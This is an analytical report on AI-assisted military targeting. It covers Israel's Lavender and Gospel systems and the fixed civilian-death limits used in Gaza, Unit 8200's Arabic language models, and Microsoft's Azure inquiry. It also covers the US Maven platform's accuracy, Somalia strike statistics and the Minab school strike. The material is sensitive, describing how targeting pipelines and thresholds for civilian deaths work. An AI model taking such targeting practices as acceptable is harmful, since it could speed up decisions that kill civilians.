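Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army applied the same limit to every junior target, without weighing the value of killing him against the harm to the people around him. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and then rose again. The limit of five made attacks difficult if the whole family was at home. For battalion and brigade commanders, the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. One source said it authorised about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

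By comparison, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the American campaign against Islamic State, said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike that might kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command.

These limits probably mattered more to civilians than Lavender's error rate did. An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombed 1,000 such houses, everyone inside died, and 10% of the targets were not militants. The strikes would kill 10,000 other occupants and 100 misidentified men, or 10,100 civilians in total. With an error-free list, the army would skip 100 of the houses, but the other 900 strikes would still kill 9,000 civilians.

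Software could still have caused much of the harm by making so many attacks possible. Before the war, officers had to gather evidence on each person separately, and they kept their target lists to a few dozen senior men. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI supplied targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. But the demand for targets came from people. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a Turkish summary of the investigation, describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war at which the military chief, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000.

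### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. Their paper *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026) calls two claims "completely false": that the systems select targets autonomously, and that the army uses them to strike in breach of international law.

The army says the Gospel combines separate sets of data and suggests buildings for an analyst to examine. It says the analyst must independently check the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. The army describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. According to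 the army, an operational commander decides whether to strike after input from other specialists, and the rules require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike and forbid approving strikes by category. The army also says the tools make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said unguided bombs are standard weapons that trained crews can release accurately, and that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields by placing fighters in homes, hospitals and schools. The IDF also said it investigates exceptional incidents. The six officers partly agreed about Hamas, but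 said the army often chose to bomb suspects in homes where there was no military activity.

| Question | The officers | The army |
|---|---|---|
| Do the systems contribute to target selection? | Yes | Yes, as aids to analysts |
| Does a person formally approve each strike? | Yes | Yes, a commander |
| May the army attack junior members of Hamas's military wing? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Lavender score people? | Yes, from 1 to 100 | No, it is a database |
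| Do analysts verify each person independently? | For junior suspects, they checked only that the target was a man | Yes, the rules require it |
| How does the army weigh civilian deaths? | It set fixed limits by rank | It assesses each strike individually |

Much of the army's reply describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did. Both accounts can be true if officers broke the rules, or if the army counted a 20-second check as independent verification. Figures on how often analysts rejected Lavender's names would help settle the matter, but the army's paper contains none.

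The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence from the army. Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre. The commander described a system, first used in 2021, that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He stressed that humans make the decisions. He did not name Lavender, so he may have meant another tool, but the army had at least one system of the kind it told the Guardian it doesn't use. The army has also changed its description of the Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but in the later paper the army denies that either tool generates targets on its own.

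### What the officers were in a position to know

The officers' testimony is credible because they described their own work, including acts they could be blamed for. They also agreed on the main points, even though some defended the system and others criticised it. Their accounts are good evidence that, in at least some targeting rooms, officers barely checked the identities of people Lavender had flagged before approving strikes on them.

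The officers' accounts are weaker evidence about the army as a whole. Six people can't have seen every unit, and the publications chose whom to interview and which answers to print. Some of what the officers reported, perhaps including the result of the sample check, may be second-hand.

The officers also disagreed about when the army bombed junior militants. One, E., said that it did so on a large scale for no more than two weeks at the start of the war, and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the other sources said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and one recalled that everyone on the lists was added to the tracking programs some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. was right about the whole army, few strikes on junior militants could have happened under the automatic policy. Alternatively, each officer may have been right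 about the place where he served. The army hasn't released the strike logs that would resolve the disagreement.

The testimony also does not connect particular deaths to particular scores. The strikes that Abraham describes in most detail, with dates and survivors, targeted senior commanders, whom the army had other ways of identifying. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. The same limit applies to legal conclusions. In netzpolitik.org's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which found that Lavender violates the law of war. That finding, like any charge of criminal recklessness, depends on how the army used the system.

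### A database of dead fighters

In 2025 the same publications and the Guardian obtained figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database that records militants' deaths. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database listed 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the army was certain it had killed 7,330 of them and thought another 1,570 were probably dead. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. The 8,900 militants make up about 17% of that total, leaving 83% as civilians.

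That percentage counts everyone else who died as a civilian. The intelligence sources said the true number of militants was probably higher, because the database leaves out fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. But studies suggest the ministry's total is also too low, so the civilian share could be lower or higher than 83%. The army confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without supplying others.

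The database covers deaths from every cause in the war, including ground fighting, so the 17% does not measure Lavender's precision. The figure is consistent with the officers' account of high limits on civilian deaths, but also with other explanations, such as inaccurate shelling or soldiers shooting unarmed people.

The list of names could be more revealing than the death count. Sources said that the army compiled it from the armed groups' own captured documents. If so, the army could check Lavender's 37,000 names against it and estimate the system's precision far better than it could from a sample of several hundred. The journalists received only the totals, so they could not do this.

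The army's older counts of dead militants relied largely on reports from commanders in the field. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". No source has said that the army trained software on such reports, but if it did, the software would learn to treat the victims' habits as signs of militancy.

### Language models and arrests in the West Bank

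Unit 8200 has also worked on a large language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) relied on three security sources who knew about the project. One said the training data included 100 billion words of Arabic. Much of it came from intercepted conversations, because spoken dialects rarely appear in writing online. The evidence for this project is firmer than for the claims about Lavender, because the officer leading it, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described it in a public lecture. Developers were still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the sources did not know whether the army had deployed it.

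The unit already used smaller language models to translate and search intercepted messages. Sources said the army uses them to find people in the West Bank who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers, and to predict who might throw stones. Commanders who don't know Arabic can then pick suspects from growing lists. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one source said. Such a quota, like the demand for more bombing targets, sets the number of names in advance.

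The people on these lists survive, but many have little chance to contest the decision. The army can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for renewable six-month periods, without charge or trial and on undisclosed evidence. The IDF declined to answer specific questions about the models and said that professionals oversee its technological tools through a rigorous process.

### Microsoft's inquiry

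Some of the intercepted calls were stored on Microsoft's servers. In its investigation, the company checked part of the officers' testimony against records that neither the officers nor the army controlled.

In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The investigation drew on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes. The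 Associated Press, as summarised by SecurityWeek, found that the army cross-checked intelligence compiled on Azure with its own AI targeting systems.

The army responded that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), cited the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions.

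These findings make the army's flat denials less persuasive and the publications' intelligence sources more credible. They don't confirm the sources' claims about airstrikes, because the investigators reviewed only Microsoft's business records, not the ministry's files. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and promised closer review of national security contracts and a new channel for staff to report concerns.

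The consequences were mainly commercial. Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* reported that the head of the Israeli subsidiary was leaving and that the inquiry had found local staff had not been open with the parent company. The Decoder pointed out that the final summary omits the departures. The inquiry concerned Microsoft's terms of service, not any particular strike, so families in Gaza could not learn from it whether an intercepted call had led to the bombing of their home. The ministry lost access to the disabled services but may still have access to the recordings. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move them to another company's cloud.

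## Official statements and strike records on the US Maven system

American officials have talked about Maven much more openly than the Israeli army has about Lavender. They have praised its speed in speeches, shown it to reporters and published running totals of the targets they struck, but they have released very little about its mistakes. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that the programme's budget is secret and that the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Kraus was reviewing *Project Maven* (2026) by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. Much of what outsiders know about how the system performed in the field comes from her hundreds of interviews. Some of her sources ran the programme and had reasons to present it well, though they also told her about many failures.

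### From drone video to a targeting platform

Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer at the Pentagon, proposed using AI to search the drone video that analysts had no time to watch. One of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the resulting demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a certain object came into view. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017.

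By December the team had sent its first models to US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked far too many objects. The operators soon disconnected it. A contractor who understood drone analysis then helped them adjust it. During a live raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

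Google supplied some of the algorithms, and Cukor wanted the company to build a "Google Earth for war" that would display the results on a map. After its employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract. Another company then maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Cukor turned to Palantir for the map display, which became the Maven Smart System.

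Officials said publicly in those years that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson told Hendrix that her reporting showed it had been intended for targeting. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for this use in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's description of an exercise that summer, in which the software searched satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

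From 2022 the corps used Maven to find Russian forces and passed their locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", a phrase that avoided the word "target". According to Kraus, the corps shared 70 points on some days and 267 on the busiest. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the defence budget.

### How a detection becomes a strike

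CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system works, drawing on Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents. For example, if a drone films a rocket launcher under trees, a computer-vision model puts a yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen. An analyst checks the label and can compare it with other information about the same place, such as radar or intercepted signals. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the platform.

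If the user selects the launcher as a target, the software lists nearby aircraft or artillery that could hit it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user chooses one. In the version Probasco observed at an Army exercise (*Building the Tech Coalition*, 2024), the request then goes up the chain of command for approval before a unit fires. Analysts can follow the strike and record the damage on the same platform.

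Much of the time Maven saves comes from joining separate databases, which can be done without machine learning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor estimated that they once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Maven changes how much people do in the decision cycle. Its developers told Manson in 2023 and 2024 that people had been involved at six points in the cycle. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three, and at one of the points a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

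### What the language model does

Maven's large language model is a later addition. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude was Maven's language model when the war with Iran began. A dispute with the Pentagon has since made its place there uncertain. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that computer vision, rather than the language model, finds the targets in images, and the language model speeds up the work that follows.

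Users can ask the system in ordinary English what is happening on the battlefield. It can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, or suggest courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

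A ranking by strategic importance is much harder to check than a label on an image, because it depends on the commander's goals and cannot be disproved by a photograph. Nobody has published how often commanders reordered such lists or removed entries from them.

Manson has also said that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). These figures measure capacity and do not show how many of the targets were valid or how many the military attacked.

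### The officials' case

Officials mainly argue that Maven lets fewer people make decisions faster. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image analysis, told a conference in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that this happened in an exercise. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that he also said analysts had gone through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision.

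In the most quoted comparison, Probasco reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Such exercises can test how quickly a small team finds a target and assigns a weapon to it, but they are a poor test of how often the team would mistake a civilian car for a military vehicle in a town where it had few other sources of information.

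Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, but some later accounts describe this goal as something Maven already does. If a 20-person cell divided the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target. That is longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described, but still a short time to check who lives in a house.

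Maven's supporters also say that it detects what tired people miss, and their best example is the person in the bushes in Somalia. In 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team blamed the delay in putting AI on drone video feeds and said that the ten would otherwise have lived. Software that detected children in the video might have prevented the strike, but nobody has publicly tested this on the Kabul footage. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained to Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

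Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI could shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems. In a Bloomberg report reposted by Jewish World Review, his spokesperson said that AI did the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. If analysts spend the time they gain on verification, their decisions should improve. Commanders can also use that time to strike more targets, and the figures they publish measure only the number of targets struck.

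### How accurate the detections are

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy are from 2024. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports from that year that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Older figures vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy one week into the first combat trials. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes models whose accuracy fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground.

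| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| First week of combat trials | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
| Afghanistan | 70% success |
| Philippines | 30% success |
| Tanks in good weather, reported in 2024 | About 60% correctly identified |
| Tanks in snow, reported in 2024 | About 30% correctly identified |

The first two rows may measure different things, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong. The tank figures are just as ambiguous. They do not separate tanks that the software missed from tanks that it mistook for something else. They also omit how often it labelled a tractor as a tank, which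 is the most dangerous of these errors for civilians.

The figures also measure single detections, and a tank that the software misses in one frame may be obvious in the next. An analyst with good video and enough time can make an unreliable detector useful. The drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines is more worrying than any single percentage, because it suggests that test results from one country do little to predict how the software will perform in the next war.

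The 2024 results probably understate what Maven can do now. Developers retrain the models often, and CSIS describes the platform as dramatically better than it was in the 2023–2024 exercises, but newer accuracy figures do not appear to be public. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the NGA started a pilot in August 2024 to accredit computer-vision models under a common standard. It has apparently released no scores for Maven. The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated how the NGA took over the programme, but the report is classified. Its one recommendation is also classified and remains open, according to the public page for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. The Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing, according to the Brennan Center.

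### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reported a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, the campaign's 38th day. That is an average of about 340 a day, below the 430 a day that the Israeli army reported for the first 35 days in Gaza.

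Maven's contribution to this is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. Cooper called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, a much smaller gain over a war the United States fought without Maven. The two comparisons may measure different things, but neither separates the effect of software from that of more aircraft, better missiles or years of planning. Manson said that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Planners can prepare targets such as headquarters and air-defence sites long before a war, and the military has not disclosed how many of the 13,000 were on older lists.

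A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. It links to a Reuters report from 20 March, weeks before the total reached that number, so the report can't be the source for the full claim. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that an algorithm found the target, or only that an officer looked at a map in Maven while choosing a weapon for a site that analysts had identified years earlier.

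The White House described all the targets as legitimate, while news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings, including a school in Minab. The published totals don't include which targets Maven proposed, which ones people rejected or what the strikes hit. Investigators would need this information to find out whether Maven made such errors more or less common.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

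An official said that AI helped to find the targets for one set of US strikes, and the military later acknowledged a civilian death in those strikes. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack in Jordan killed three Americans. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified his remains.

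Later that month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg about the role of machine learning in the strikes: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." In late 2024 the military reported that two civilians had "more likely than not" died in the strikes, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an Independent article. In mid-2025 a Pentagon review acknowledged one civilian casualty.

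Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in wars, identified him as al-Rawi. For *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, Airwars asked the military whether AI had contributed to the mistake. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

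The first reply offers little reassurance. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says they have never examined the technology behind the choice of target, so an investigation of the usual kind would find no sign of AI even if Maven had flagged the car. The second reply is strange because the military had already accepted responsibility for a death in that night's strikes, and it should know which of its strikes belonged to the operation.

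Moore spoke about the strikes as a group, however, and computer vision may have helped find only some of the targets. There is therefore still no proof that al-Rawi died in an AI-assisted strike.

Some of Maven's defenders have told Manson that the platform could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and lets investigators follow each decision afterwards. In this case, either nobody kept such a record or the military did not use it to answer the question. The other elements of accountability were weak too. The military answered journalists, but no independent body is known to have questioned the people who chose the target, and nobody is known to have faced any consequences. In a January 2025 letter to the family, the then Air Force chief of staff expressed condolences but did not explain the strike. The family says it received no compensation from the United States.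 The Iraqi Red Crescent offered about £141 towards repairs to their house.

### A vehicle in Barisha

Maven may have contributed to civilian deaths years earlier. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe a previously unreported part of that night. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

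Shabibi connects this detection to three farm workers who were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Helicopter fire killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If Shabibi has matched the right vehicle, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in an accuracy test. Officials praise Maven for finding just this kind of overlooked object. The mistake was the commander's decision, made in the middle of a raid, that the people inside were a threat. Better detection makes such situations more frequent, because each additional object that software finds near a battle is another that somebody has to judge quickly. Unlike al-Rawi's family,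 Barakat got a review, but he could not have raised Maven's part in the attack because nobody had told him of it.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also tried to measure Maven's effect over many strikes. His analysis in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row and last column of the table are calculated from these counts.

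| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The remaining 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, but that part of the change is statistically weak. The shares in the table correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and a little over 30 out of 153, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

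Maven could have caused the additional strikes, since it was partly meant to find more targets, but President Donald Trump had also loosened the rules earlier in 2017 by declaring part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, commanders there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and accepts that outsiders can hardly isolate the role of AI while the Pentagon conceals which strikes used it.

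Strike totals in Somalia under different presidents suggest that looser rules are a better explanation than Maven. Common Dreams reports 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Strikes became rarer under Biden even though Maven spread through the whole military during his term and was far more capable than in 2017. After Trump returned to office and lifted restrictions again, the annual total reached 124 in 2025, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). Maven may make it easier to carry out many strikes, but whether the military does so seems to depend on the president's policy.

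Using the date of Maven's arrival to separate the "before" and "after" periods is also a problem. The operators at Baledogle disconnected the software soon after they received it, so some of the strikes in the "after" period probably did not involve AI. The looser rules took effect before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some of their effect.

Choosing different periods reverses part of the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an older Airwars comparison of Trump's first term with the Bush and Obama years, which lists at least 59 alleged civilian deaths in 67 American actions before Trump and at least 134 in 276 actions under him. Alleged deaths per action fell from about 0.9 to 0.5. The older figures include ground operations and cover a decade of very different fighting, so they don't show that Maven protected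 civilians either.

The death counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, counting only deaths that the military confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 for just four of those years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole period. He probably included reports that Airwars considers weaker, unless Airwars has since revised its records. Weaker reports can still be true, but if local journalists covered strikes more closely after 2017, that would explain some of the apparent rise in deaths.

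None of these objections undermines Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The Intercept's headline gets the order of events right, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the deaths, which the data can't establish. A convincing test would compare similar strikes with and without Maven, using the military's own logs.

Official casualty figures do not reliably show how many civilians US strikes have killed in Somalia. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted two civilian deaths by early 2020, when Airwars had counted between 71 and 139. The command has since confirmed a few more, but in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes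 in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), the command has carried out at least 104 strikes there in 2026, and anyone who wants to know how many civilians they killed has to rely on local reports.

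## Inquiries into the strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike has come under far closer scrutiny than any American strike in Somalia. The Pentagon investigated but had released nothing by mid-September, so its findings are known only from officials who spoke to journalists. A United Nations fact-finding mission investigated separately and reported that month. Both inquiries attribute the strike to the United States and blame poor checking of the target. They appear to differ on what intelligence led to the strike, and neither has settled what part AI played.

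### A school on a former naval site

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that a fair amount of public information indicated that a school was there. A reviewer with only old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, but comparing old and new images would have immediately raised that doubt.

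The attack came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026), the bombing of Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and by 10 the staff were reportedly phoning parents to collect their children. Accounts differ on when the missiles hit the school. The Prospect puts the strike a little less than an hour after those first calls. A teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), who was in the yard with her preschoolers, remembered the first missile hitting at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. The UN mission places the strike between 10.30 and 11.30. Many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first message and the strike.

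Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present and counts three missiles, while the UN mission found that two hit the school. These disagreements matter little for understanding how the military chose the target. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within days that the attackers had used highly accurate guided munitions and that these had not strayed off course. The mistake was therefore in the choice of the building.

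### The death toll

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | at least 110 |
| Iranian authorities, quoted by The New York Times in March | at least 175 | not stated |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission, September | at least 156 | about 120 |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |

The early Iranian figures were rough. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records an official announcement of at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but the same announcement listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. After further investigation and DNA tests, the prosecutor lowered the total death toll from 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. The reduction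 makes the later number more credible, since a government that wanted to exaggerate the toll would have had no reason to announce a lower one.

Airwars identified by name all 157 people in its minimum count, which was previously 152. It accepts a government list only if independent sources support it. The UN mission's figure is the same as the prosecutor's and may be based on it, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Many articles still give 168 or 175, but later work has superseded those figures.

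### What officials said about the Pentagon's review

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school. On 11 March The New York Times reported a military investigation's preliminary finding, which Human Rights Watch summarised in *Iran* (2026). According to that finding, American forces were attacking the naval base, and officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

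According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, by which time the building had become a primary school. The note went unseen because the systems involved did not exchange information. The United States therefore had the information that would have saved the school, but the people preparing the strike apparently never received it.

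Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, citing officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence. Erfan writes that the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians, and that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take analysts hours. A summary in the Ukrainian outlet Focus, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), identifies the system as Maven.

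Some news coverage blames AI more than these causes support. The newsletter's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, although the newsletter lists AI last among the causes. The Indian news site Mathrubhumi (2026) attributes the mistake to the Maven Smart System in its headline. But overreliance on a system does not mean that the system malfunctioned. A platform can accurately display what its databases contain and still mislead people who assume that someone has kept them up to date.

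The review could be strong evidence, because its investigators could interview the people involved and examine their records. The public has only what unnamed officials chose to pass on. Those officials may stress the software's role to protect colleagues, or human error to protect an expensive programme.

### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. Its three independent experts are led by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. In their report, they also accuse the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss them as partial to Iran.

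The most detailed account of the UN investigators' evidence on Minab comes from an activist site, YAC News, in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The investigators interviewed 73 people for their whole report, which also covers the crackdown, and studied satellite images, videos, photographs and munitions. They counted seven points of detonation across the school and the naval base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. After the first missile hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, and the second missile then hit the storey they had gone to. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk.

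The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

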